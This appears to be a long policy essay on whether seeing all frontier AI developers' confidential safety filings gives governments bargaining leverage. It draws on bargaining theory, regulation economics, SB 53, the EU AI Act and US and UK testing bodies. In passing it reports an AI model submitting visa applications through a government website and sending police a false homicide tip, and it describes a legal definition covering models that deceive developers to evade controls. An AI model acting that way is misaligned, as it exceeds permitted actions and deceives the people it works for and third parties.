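# Whether seeing every frontier AI developer's safety filings gives a government agency bargaining power

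## The claim, and what bargaining power consists of

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They now give governments much unpublished material, including risk assessments, incident reports and test results, as well as early access to unreleased models. A safety filing is any such material or access that a developer provides in confidence. A safety agency is the public body that receives it, whether or not it has enforcement powers.

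The main US safety agency is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the Commerce Department. In May 2026 its parent institute, NIST, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can test the model's abilities thoroughly. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*, so one office has agreements with five developers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also lists early access to leading models and "privileged access" to the companies' development approaches among its assets.

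An agency that has every frontier AI developer's safety filings can see how the companies compare, which no developer can see from its own files. The claim is that this knowledge, the cross-company view, gives a government bargaining power, meaning the ability to move the terms of a deal in its favour.

The claim that seeing every developer's filings gives an agency bargaining power can mean three different things. First, the agency can rank the developers. When one company says its safeguards are as strong as the technology allows, officials can check the statement against the results of four others. Second, the agency can play developers off against each other, for instance by telling one company that a competitor has already accepted a term that the company is refusing. Third, the agency can predict better than any one developer what the developers will do, including which conditions they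 will resist and when the next jump in capability will come, because each company knows its own plans but has to guess at the rest.

An agency can have one of these abilities without the others. Only playing developers off against one another is itself bargaining. A ranking or a forecast helps the government only if officials use it in an actual deal. An agency might rank five developers perfectly and gain nothing, because the government is not buying anything from them and wants nothing they are unwilling to give.

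Most writing on AI policy starts from the complaint that governments know too little, which is compatible with the claim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an information asymmetry in which developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose and how their models did on internal tests, and policymakers often do not. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) says that regulators cannot independently determine whether a system used only in-house exists, let alone what it can do. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that regulators find it hard not to defer to the expertise of the firms they regulate. A developer can know far more than the agency about its own model while the agency knows more about the field. The claim requires that knowledge of the field be worth something in a negotiation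 even when the agency knows little about the particular firm.

### Seeing, blocking and buying

A government may get its way with an AI company through information, legal authority (the power to block or penalise) or purchasing power (money to spend, and the freedom to spend it elsewhere). Accounts of AI policy often fail to distinguish these, though political scientists have long done so. Margetts (2015), drawing on a book written with Christopher Hood, lists four ingredients of any policy: nodality (a central place in social and information networks), authority, treasure (money or its equivalent) and organization (staff, buildings and equipment). Organization matters here mainly because it makes the other three usable. For example, AISI's £66 million a year pays for people who can read a filing and notice what is odd in it.

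The clearest account of how seeing differs from blocking comes from international relations. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) studied global networks in which most traffic passes through a few hubs. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponised interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain "a bargaining advantage" over others. Farrell and Newman describe two ways of doing this. The panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer can watch everybody, is the power a state gets from reading what passes through a hub. The chokepoint effect is the power to cut others off from the hub or penalise their use of it. They distinguish both from market power, which a country has simply because its economy is large.

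A state can have the power to extract information from a network without the power to cut others off from it. The United States and its allies could do both through SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks, so long as they agreed among themselves. In internet communications, the United States could oblige the hub companies to hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions for shutting other states out. AISI is in roughly the same position with AI developers, since it tests unreleased models under voluntary arrangements and has no power to stop a release. Farrell and Newman do think access to information is useful by itself. They write that information from a hub helps a state to counter an adversary's moves and to "conduct negotiations".

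That is the closest this literature comes to endorsing the claim, but the analogy is looser than it looks. A bank that wants to move money abroad can hardly avoid SWIFT, and it sends messages because it needs the payments to go through. A developer, by contrast, writes a safety filing for the observer. It knows what the filing contains, chose much of the content and, where the arrangement is voluntary, could stop filing. The analogy does hold in one respect, since only the hub has every sender's messages and can compare them.

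Writers on AI have given more attention to the chokepoint effect. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* applied it to Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, under which the National Security Agency designates certain systems as covered frontier models. The order asks developers to give the government access to these models 30 days before they go to other "trusted partners", a term it does not define. It invokes no statute and disclaims any mandatory licence. The essay argues that the White House and a few large firms could still use the scheme to control the market by deciding together who counts as a trusted partner. This argument is about access, and it would hold even if officials learned nothing during the 30 days.

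### What moves a price

To judge how much any of these things is worth, we need an account of what a bargainer can expect to get. The standard account is Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Nash considered two rational people who can both gain from a deal but have to agree on its terms, and started from what each would have without cooperation. He then set conditions on a reasonable bargain. No other available deal should be better for both sides. If the two are in symmetrical positions, they should do equally well. Removing deals they would not have chosen should not change the result. Nash proved that the only bargain that meets these conditions is the one that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. If the parties can pay each other in money, that bargain splits the gain equally.

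Suppose a model is worth 100 to a government and costs the developer 40 to supply. At a price *p*, the government gains 100 − *p* and the developer gains *p* − 40. The product (100 − *p*)(*p* − 40) is largest when *p* is 70, and each side then gains 30.

An outside option is what a party gets if the negotiation fails. Suppose the government's outside option is a deal with a rival supplier that would leave it 45 better off. The government now gains from the first developer only what it gets beyond 45, so the product becomes (55 − *p*)(*p* − 40) and the price falls to 47.5. The developer's gain drops from 30 to 7.5 because of the rival's offer, even though the developer's model is the same as before and nobody has learned anything new about it.

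How much the rival deal helps the government depends on the kind of alternative it offers. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, distinguish what a party receives during talks from what it would receive by walking out. The figure of 47.5 applies if the government benefits from the rival deal during the talks, as it would if its staff were already using the rival's model and kept using it. If the government has to break off talks to get the rival deal, that deal matters only if it is worth more than what the government would have got from the bargain anyway, in which case the government gets exactly what the rival deal is worth. In the example, 45 is more than 30, so the government gets 45 and pays 55.

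Under the walking-out rule, a rival deal worth only 25 would leave the price at 70. The conventional method, which treats the same deal as the fallback in Nash's product, would put the price at 57.5. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) compared the two predictions in the laboratory, and the walking-out rule performed well against the conventional method. A government with a poor alternative may therefore get nothing from it, however thoroughly its testers have studied the rival's model.

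Legal authority lowers the price by making refusal worse for the developer. Suppose there is no rival, but the government can make a refusal cost the developer 20, say by holding up a release. The product becomes (100 − *p*)(*p* − 20) and the price falls from 70 to 60, even if no official has read a filing. Developers can have alternatives too. If the developer could make a profit of 20 by selling the same computing capacity to a bank, and faced no penalty for refusing, the price would rise from 70 to 80.

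### Where information comes in

Nash assumed that each bargainer has "full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other", so safety filings would be of no use to his bargainers. Information can change a deal only if it changes what somebody believes, and in the example the relevant beliefs are about costs, values and alternatives.

If the developer's true cost is 40 but the government believes it is 60, and the two split the gain as the government sees it, the price is 80 instead of 70. The extra 10 is an information rent, the gain a firm keeps because the other side does not know its true costs or abilities. Evidence of the true cost would remove it. But safety filings cover capabilities, risks and incidents, so they are more likely to affect beliefs about value or alternatives than beliefs about cost.

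Learning more about the model's value can lower or raise the price the government pays. If testing shows that the model is worth only 80 for the job, an even split gives a price of 60, which saves the government 10. If testing shows that the model is worth 120, and the developer knows that the government knows this, an even split gives a price of 80, and the government would have paid less without the information. The developer may well know what the government has learned, because it submitted the filing.

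Seeing every company's filings could change beliefs about the government's alternatives in a way that a single filing cannot. Suppose officials had thought the rival's model unfit for the work, but confidential tests show that it is good enough and that buying it would leave the government 45 better off after paying for it. The price can now fall from 70 to 47.5, provided that the rival is willing to sell and officials can persuade the first developer, which has never seen the test results, that the rival's model is adequate. Tests can also show that an apparent competitor's model is inadequate, which means the government's position is weaker than the agency had hoped. The agency may still benefit from keeping this quiet for as long as the developer believes the competitor is a real alternative.

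### A test

The contribution of confidential information is the difference between the actual outcome and the one the government would have reached with the same legal powers and budget but only public information. If the rival's abilities and price were already public, the government would have paid 47.5 even without the filings. If only confidential tests showed that the rival was an adequate substitute, the filings account for the whole drop of 22.5, although the drop also required a rival to exist.

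Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down its Fable 5 and Mythos models, and that the government imposed export controls that led the company to take them offline entirely. Private information played a part, since Amazon had warned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent of a jailbreak, a way round Fable's guardrails. So the answer to the test is probably yes. But the warning came from another company and not from a safety filing, nobody had to compare developers to act on it, and without the export-control power it would not have led to the models going offline. One commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubted that the model had seriously alarmed officials, and pointed to their long feud with Anthropic over military use of its models, in which the government had called the company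 a supply-chain risk. If that is right, information mattered even less, and the episode was part of a dispute in which the government mixed its roles as customer and regulator.

Other observers also emphasize the government's authority. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the executive order a de facto preapproval regime. It cited the Fable case and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which was apparently going to only a small set of US companies at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework that followed in August in much the same way. A developer that expects to need permission has reason to give way before anyone shows it how it compares with its rivals.

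There is no public record of a government using safety filings to win better terms in a negotiation. The closest official statement is in the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, which says that AISI's findings feed into "day‑to‑day engagement" with AI companies, but the benefits it names are stronger safeguards and better-informed decisions about deployment. The lack of a recorded case is weaker evidence because the agencies don't work in the open. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the White House had not released its August framework. In November PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) gave CAISI's new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and reported that its officials were now making informal reports to a White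 House office. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). As it publishes less, its private knowledge could matter more in a deal, but people outside government will find it harder to check whether it does.

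## What developers report, to whom, and who else in government can read it

Safety filings can improve a government's terms only if they contain something a negotiator can use and the negotiator, or someone advising them, gets to read them. It is not obvious that either condition is met. As of December 2026, no single office receives everything. Developers send safety material to California, the EU, the UK and several US federal offices that have been competing for control of it. New York will also start receiving material in January 2027.

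### California and New York

The most detailed public rules are in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It puts heavier duties on large developers, whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives two kinds of confidential filing.

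One filing is the incident report, which a developer must submit within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident. It gives the date, a short account of what happened, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use (use of a model inside the company). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the appropriate authority, which may be a police force rather than the Office.

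The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), tampering with them, and loss of control of a model count only if someone is killed or hurt as a result. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophe, which the law sets at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of such a catastrophe.

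An official who read only California's incident reports might miss problems that the press has covered. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, reported two episodes from the autumn of 2026: an Anthropic test model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, and an Anthropic model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The White House thought this serious enough to demand that every AI company report incidents immediately. But the wording of SB 53 does not seem to have required Anthropic to report either episode to California, since neither appears to have injured anyone or come close to what the law counts as a catastrophe.

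The other filing is a summary of any assessment the company has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. Only large developers must file it. They do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate to the Office in writing. This is the more interesting document for anyone comparing companies, because it can cover models that are not on sale and that rivals cannot try. But the law sets no format for it, and each company assesses risk under a framework it wrote itself. The law also excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so a summary need not cover what a developer's models do for the Pentagon.

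It is hard to tell how many companies file, because SB 53 names none and its computing threshold depends on figures that the developer holds. The legislature asked the state's Department of Technology to consider, in a yearly review starting by January 2027, definitions that outsiders could verify. According to Cal OES's page about the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, members of the public can use the same online portal as developers. From January 2027, Cal OES must write an annual report on incidents using anonymized and aggregated information, so readers will not learn which company reported what.

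Some of what California learns is public. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, with redactions for trade secrets and security. Rivals can read these summaries too, so the summaries give the state no advantage.

Two other clauses could reduce the number of filings California receives. The Office may accept a federal reporting rule in place of the state's incident rule, even if California receives no reports under the federal rule. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A federal buyer could in theory negotiate a contract that prevents a developer from reporting to California, though there is no public sign that one has tried.

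Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. It will require large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 the office has no reports to compare.

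### Brussels

The European Commission's AI Office receives the widest compulsory reporting. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks when the computing used to train a general-purpose model passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The law presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk", and the developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These rules apply to any company that puts such a model on the European market, wherever it is based.

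In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice that explains how to comply with the Act. Companies that sign it send the AI Office their safety framework and, for each model, a report covering evaluation results, safeguards, and the reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. They must first report a serious incident within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, with the two-day limit applying to serious disruption of critical infrastructure. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

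On paper, this is a better view across companies than any American office has, because more companies have to file, the law imposes large fines on those that don't, and the Code gives the reports a common outline. But the model report is due at about the time the model goes on sale, when customers and competitors can start testing it themselves. A negotiator who wants to know something before the rest of the market would learn more from the agencies that test unreleased models.

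### Washington and London

CAISI's agreements give it access to the models themselves, so its staff can produce their own evidence instead of relying on the developer's description. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave CAISI's parent institute access to major new models before and after release, but provided for no public transparency and did not include all frontier companies. The three agreements that followed in May 2026 still left out Meta, and all five are voluntary.

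The 30-day reviews under Executive Order 14409 are another voluntary route. The order calls for a classified process that measures models' ability at cyber operations to decide which count as covered frontier models. According to the Congressional Research Service, companies that take part may collaborate more closely with the government on security, but may also face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). The Service also warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. Outsiders cannot tell whether any have declined, because the August framework remains unpublished.

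The newest federal channel is for incidents. On 9 October the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump had just set up, told AI companies that notifying the government of incidents was "not optional". They wanted immediate disclosure, whereas California allows 15 days, and they did not limit it to deaths, injuries or catastrophes. But Curi and colleagues pointed out that the statement did not make clear what would happen to a company that did not report. The task force's leaders cited a "critical national security obligation" and a memorandum of understanding with the developers, but no statute. The planned reporting system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

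The memorandum appears to be the accord that developers reached with the president in late September. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies with CAISI agreements include Microsoft but neither Meta nor Nvidia. So even an official who could read everything from both arrangements would find only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in both sets of files.

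Developers that give AISI early access have no deadlines to meet and face no penalty for stopping, so AISI's view is the easiest to interrupt, as the White House showed in September. It is also potentially the deepest, because AISI has money and staff.

### What a negotiator would look for

Officials designed all these channels to find dangers, and the contents reflect that. The table compares those contents with what someone negotiating a contract with a developer would want to know.

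| What a negotiator would like to know | In safety filings? | Who else may know |
|---|---|---|
| What an unreleased model can do | Yes, mainly through CAISI's and AISI's tests | Outside evaluators working for the developer |
| What has gone wrong | Partly, since definitions of an incident differ | Other developers, where they share warnings |
| Computing power used in training | In the EU, on request | Cloud and chip suppliers |
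| Cost of running the model for a customer | No | Cloud suppliers and investors, in part |
| Prices and terms that other customers got | No | Those customers, and cloud companies that resell the model |
| The lowest offer the developer would accept | No | Nobody outside the company |

The filings contain almost nothing about what a model costs to supply. The closest data is in the EU, where a developer must document the computing power, training time and energy that went into a model and give the AI Office those records on request. An economist could use them to estimate the cost of training. But the developer has already spent that money by the time of a sale and cannot recover it by refusing the deal. The cost that matters for the price is that of running the model for one more customer, which depends on chips, energy contracts and how efficiently the company serves its users.

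The filings look more useful for negotiating some terms other than price. Suppose a department is about to sign a three-year contract for a developer's current model, and testers in another office have spent two weeks with a much better one from a competitor. The department would be wise to ask for a shorter contract or a right to switch. Or suppose an incident report shows that a company took a month to notice that one of its models was misusing outside systems. A buyer who knew this could insist on better monitoring and faster notification. In both cases the official has a better idea of what to ask for, but whether the developer agrees still depends on how much it wants the contract.

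No reporting channel shows the least favorable terms a developer would accept. Officials might guess them from how the company behaved in earlier deals, but contracting staff are the ones who know that history, and they would know it even without safety filings.

### Who else can compare the developers

Several private parties can also see across the companies, and some of them see things that the safety agencies do not. The claim that this view gives an agency bargaining power would be strongest if the agency alone had it.

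The big cloud companies are the clearest case. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and resells its models, and in 2025 it agreed to supply OpenAI with computing worth $38 billion. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI and agreed in the same year to invest in Anthropic. Google owns part of Anthropic, sells it chips and competes with it. These companies know how much computing their customers buy, what they pay and how fast their needs are growing, none of which appears in the safety filings. Contracts and internal barriers presumably restrict who may use this knowledge and how. Still, the June warning to the Treasury secretary about Anthropic's Fable model came from Amazon. An investor with stakes in two developers may similarly see financial figures from both, and has more reason than any safety agency to study their margins.

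Outside evaluators also work across companies. The research groups METR and Apollo Research have each tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic before release. The September accord will probably add more such evaluators, since its six signatories are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Few firms have the skills for this work. If several developers hire the same one, its staff could see about as much across companies as CAISI does, and perhaps in more detail, since auditors can usually ask to see how a company works as well as what its model does.

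Developers are less isolated from one another than the claim implies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. That same year, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. A developer can also buy access to any competitor's public model and test it the same day.

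A safety agency still has access that none of these parties has in full. It can examine several competitors' models before release, sometimes with the safeguards off, and it may receive reports of failures that a company would not willingly show a competitor. This advantage is largest in the weeks before a release and shrinks once the model is on sale. It lasts longer for models that a developer keeps for its own use, if the agency gets to see them.

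### How Washington made its view more exclusive

During 2026 the US government took two steps that left fewer people with the same information as its own officials.

In June the administration told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations. Until then the centre had published some of its comparisons, including one in September 2025 of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models with American ones. According to ABC News, members of Congress were asking by August why the reports had stopped.

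The second step came in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Politico's reporting, cited by Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior official explained that the companies were American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The stated aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners got the models. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI, saying that only a set of US organizations could use it and that the company was working with the government to widen access. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined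 to submit a model.

The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, relays a Telegraph report of 11 October that the administration had reversed itself and that American developers could again give AISI early access. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had commented. If the Telegraph is right, AISI's access in December 2026 again depends on what each developer chooses to offer. But the episode shows that a government could shut out another government's testers, at least for a few weeks, by asking developers to do so, without relying on a contract or statute. Anthropic had good reason to comply, since the same administration had used export controls against it in June.

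Keeping a model from AISI weakens Britain's bargaining position more than it strengthens America's. When US officials negotiate with OpenAI, it matters little whether a British official has also seen Anthropic's latest model, provided that official keeps quiet. The publication halt matters more, because it leaves US officials knowing something that the company they are negotiating with does not. If CAISI publishes a comparison, every company learns where it stands, and a US negotiator can no longer surprise it.

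Confidentiality also makes negotiators harder to believe. If a negotiator tells OpenAI that a rival did better on a confidential test, OpenAI has no CAISI report to check the claim against and may reasonably suspect a bluff. A government that had published its evaluations fairly in the past would be easier to believe.

### From the testers to the negotiators

An official who negotiates with developers may not work in the office that receives the filings. For example, a California official buying software for the state might want to see what OpenAI and Google have filed. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to limit access to the internal-use summaries to people with "a specific need to know". The law does not define that need, so the buyer might try to argue for one, but the argument would clearly be weak.

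Incident reports can be shared more widely. The Office or the state's Attorney General may send them, along with reports from employees who warn of serious danger at a developer, to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". The sender must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The clause allowing this does not limit recipients to those doing safety work, so an incident report could lawfully reach a department that also buys AI. However, incidents are narrowly defined, and there are probably few reports. The law places the tightest limits on the internal-use summaries, which would help most in comparing companies, and does not list them among the documents that may be shared.

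The EU's AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to keep confidential the trade secrets and other information they obtain under it. In Britain, the government set up AISI inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also signed partnership agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. AISI's testers and the officials who negotiated with the companies answered to the same minister. That makes it easy for them to talk, but no public record shows that testers passed one company's results to colleagues negotiating with another.

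The detailed rules on who in the US federal government may see a developer's material under Executive Order 14409 are presumably in the unpublished framework, but the list of agencies that had to write it is public. According to the Congressional Research Service, the National Security Agency leads on the classified testing process and pre-release access, together with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Defense Department. The Defense Department also helps with a separate framework under which companies disclose their models to the government. Three days after the order, a presidential memorandum told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. The Defense Department therefore helps set the rules for examining unreleased models while also trying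 to obtain such models for its own use.

An older link between the testers and a government buyer dates from November 2024, when CAISI, under its previous name, set up a working group on national security testing with other agencies. The Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office was a member from the start, and in July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Its membership does not prove that it saw results for individual companies, and nothing published indicates that it used any.

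By contrast, the General Services Administration, the civilian purchasing agency that negotiates software deals for agencies across the government, is not among the bodies that the Congressional Research Service lists for the order. Any information its negotiators get from the filings reaches them informally.

### Who controls CAISI

Who in government sees CAISI's findings depends on who runs CAISI, and officials have spent much of 2026 disputing who that should be. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), drawing on The Information, reports that around April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. They were Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office later made the request about AISI. By October the administration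 was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to where AI decisions were made.

This was one of several disputes. In October, Curi (2026) wrote in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the new task force would have to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". The centre's informal reports to a White House office have also divided opinion. In an Associated Press story that ABC News carried, critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

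The new arrangement gives the government one advantage in bargaining, because a finding that once had to pass from a technical institute through a cabinet department can now go straight to people who deal with the companies' chief executives. But the critics' worry also applies here, because a shorter route to the White House does not help the government's position if the White House wants good relations with a developer more than it wants better terms. And if staff report informally, it will be hard to establish later whether a test result affected a deal.

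The centre also has very little capacity. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, to deal with companies that release new models every few months. In April the administration hired a director and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has filled in since. Other staff have left too. An office like this may manage to test each model as it arrives, but preparing comparisons for negotiators is extra work and requires knowledge of contracts and markets that model testers may not have.

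Developers' reports may reach a government negotiator more easily through the task force than through CAISI. The task force's four leaders include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defense. According to Stan, Michael will build the system through which developers report incidents. He was the Pentagon's main negotiator with Anthropic in the dispute over military use of its models. If the system works as planned, Michael will be in charge of the government's early warnings about every AI company while being one of its chief negotiators with the industry.

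That plan, which has not yet been carried out, is the closest thing to a direct link between safety filings and government negotiations that anyone has made public. The warnings would cover breaches and failures, so Michael would learn which companies had trouble but little about whose model was best. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), and its 120 days run until mid-February 2027.

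## How comparing firms exposes what each one hides

An official who negotiates with AI developers and can read all their filings still has to work out what the comparison reveals. Economists studied this problem long before AI developers existed, because water, gas and electricity companies know far more about their own costs than their regulators do. The economists found that a regulator can often work out what one firm is hiding by looking at similar firms. In theory, the regulator can sometimes recover everything the firm gains from its secret, but this requires powers that safety agencies mostly lack.

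### Why a firm says that things are expensive

A firm that can meet a government's demand cheaply gains by claiming that the cost is high. Suppose a government wants to pay a developer to build a safeguard, such as a filter that stops a model from helping with biological weapons. The safeguard costs the developer either 40 or 70. The developer knows which, but the government thinks the two are equally likely. If the government offers 70, the developer will accept in either case, and if its cost is 40, it keeps the extra 30, which is called its information rent.

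The government could instead offer 40 and refuse to go higher. A low-cost developer would accept, but a high-cost one would decline, so the government would go without the safeguard half the time. If the safeguard is worth 120 to the government, offering 70 leaves it 50 better off. Offering 40 leaves it 80 better off half the time, or 40 on average, so it should offer 70. If the safeguard is worth less than 100, the government does better by offering 40 and risking a refusal. Because it doesn't know the developer's cost, the government either overpays or sometimes loses a deal that would have been good for both sides.

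Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, set out the standard version of this problem for a monopoly that sells many units. A low-cost firm that pretends to be a high-cost one gains the cost difference on every unit a high-cost firm would sell. If the difference is 30 per unit and a high-cost firm would sell 10 units, the regulator has to leave an honest low-cost firm a rent of at least 300, or the firm will lie. The regulator can reduce this rent by setting the high-cost firm's price above its cost, so that it sells fewer units. If it sells 8, for example, the rent falls to 240. But if the firm really does have high costs, its customers then pay too much and buy too little. A regulator that sees only one firm can do no better than balance these two losses.

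Businesses claim that AI safety rules are expensive. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a 2021 report's claim that the EU's AI Act would add substantial "overhead on all AI spending", though the paper itself disputes the belief that safety oversight is a prohibitive burden on AI development. An official who hears from one company that one safeguard is expensive has no good way to tell whether that is true.

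Developers do not always want their costs to look high, though. Armstrong and Sappington describe a case in which a firm can exaggerate one of its costs only by understating another, and if the two are suitably balanced, it gains nothing by lying. Some developers may face a similar constraint, because a company that tells the government a safeguard would be ruinously expensive may find it harder to persuade hospitals and banks that it can supply safe models at a good price.

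### Paying each firm according to the others' costs

In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, Shleifer (1985) proposed that a regulator set one firm's terms by the reported performance of similar firms, an approach called yardstick competition, instead of relying on what the firm says about itself. In the basic model, several identical monopolies each serve a separate market, and each can spend money to lower its unit cost. The regulator does not know how far costs could fall, but it can see each firm's spending and resulting unit cost.

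The regulator announces in advance that it will set each firm's terms using only the average figures of all the other firms. Each firm must charge a price equal to the others' average unit cost, and it receives a lump sum equal to their average spending on cost reduction.

Suppose four water companies have unit costs of 50, 50, 50 and 62, and each must charge the average cost of the other three. The fourth company charges 50 and loses 12 on every unit, while the others charge 54. If the fourth company pads its accounts to show a cost of 74, it still has to charge 50 and only raises the others' price to 58. If it cuts its cost from 62 to 50, it keeps the whole saving of 12. Every company therefore has a reason to cut costs as long as the saving exceeds the expense. Because the companies are otherwise identical, they all end up with the same cost and a price equal to it, and none of them keeps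 any rent.

*Yardstick competition* (Canoy, Hindriks and Vollaard, 2000), a study for the Dutch government's economic research bureau, describes each firm as competing with a "shadow-firm" made up of the others. Shleifer extended the scheme to firms that differ in ways the regulator can observe and correct for. But Armstrong and Sappington point out that the regulator then needs detailed knowledge of those differences. If it gets the corrections wrong, some firms will be in financial trouble and others will keep large rents.

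### Taking away the whole rent

Shleifer's regulator sees actual costs. An agency that relies on developers' reports has a harder problem, because those reports may be false. Two papers on auctions show how a principal (the party that sets the terms) can deal with this. *Optimal Selling Strategies under Uncertainty for a Discriminating Monopolist* (Cremer and McLean, 1985) gives conditions under which a seller can take the entire gain that buyers would otherwise make from their private information. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Cremer and McLean, 1988) works out exactly when a seller can do as well as if it knew what every bidder was willing to pay. This is possible because each bidder's private information is also evidence about the other bidders. The same reasoning applies to a buyer whose suppliers know their own costs.

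Suppose the government wants the safeguard from two developers. Each developer's cost is equally likely to be 40 or 70, and their costs match 80% of the time because they use similar research and face similar technical problems. The government asks each developer to report its cost. A developer that reports 40 receives 40. A developer that reports 70 receives 80 if its rival also reports 70, but only 30 if its rival reports 40. The table shows what a developer can expect if its rival is honest.

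| True cost | Reported cost | Payment if rival reports 40 | Payment if rival reports 70 | Expected payment | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 | 30 (20% likely) | 80 (80% likely) | 70 | 0 |
| 40 | 70 | 30 (80% likely) | 80 (20% likely) | 40 | 0 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 70 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | −30 |

An honest high-cost developer expects 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 30, which is exactly 70. A low-cost developer that claims 70 expects 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 80, or 40, so it gains nothing by lying. The two expectations differ because a developer with a low cost knows that its rival probably has a low cost too, and so probably will not back up its story. If the government wants lying to be a losing move, it can change the payments to 81 and 26. An honest high-cost developer still expects 70, but a liar now expects 37 and loses 3. (If both developers always reported 70, each would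 receive 80, so the scheme works only if they do not collude.)

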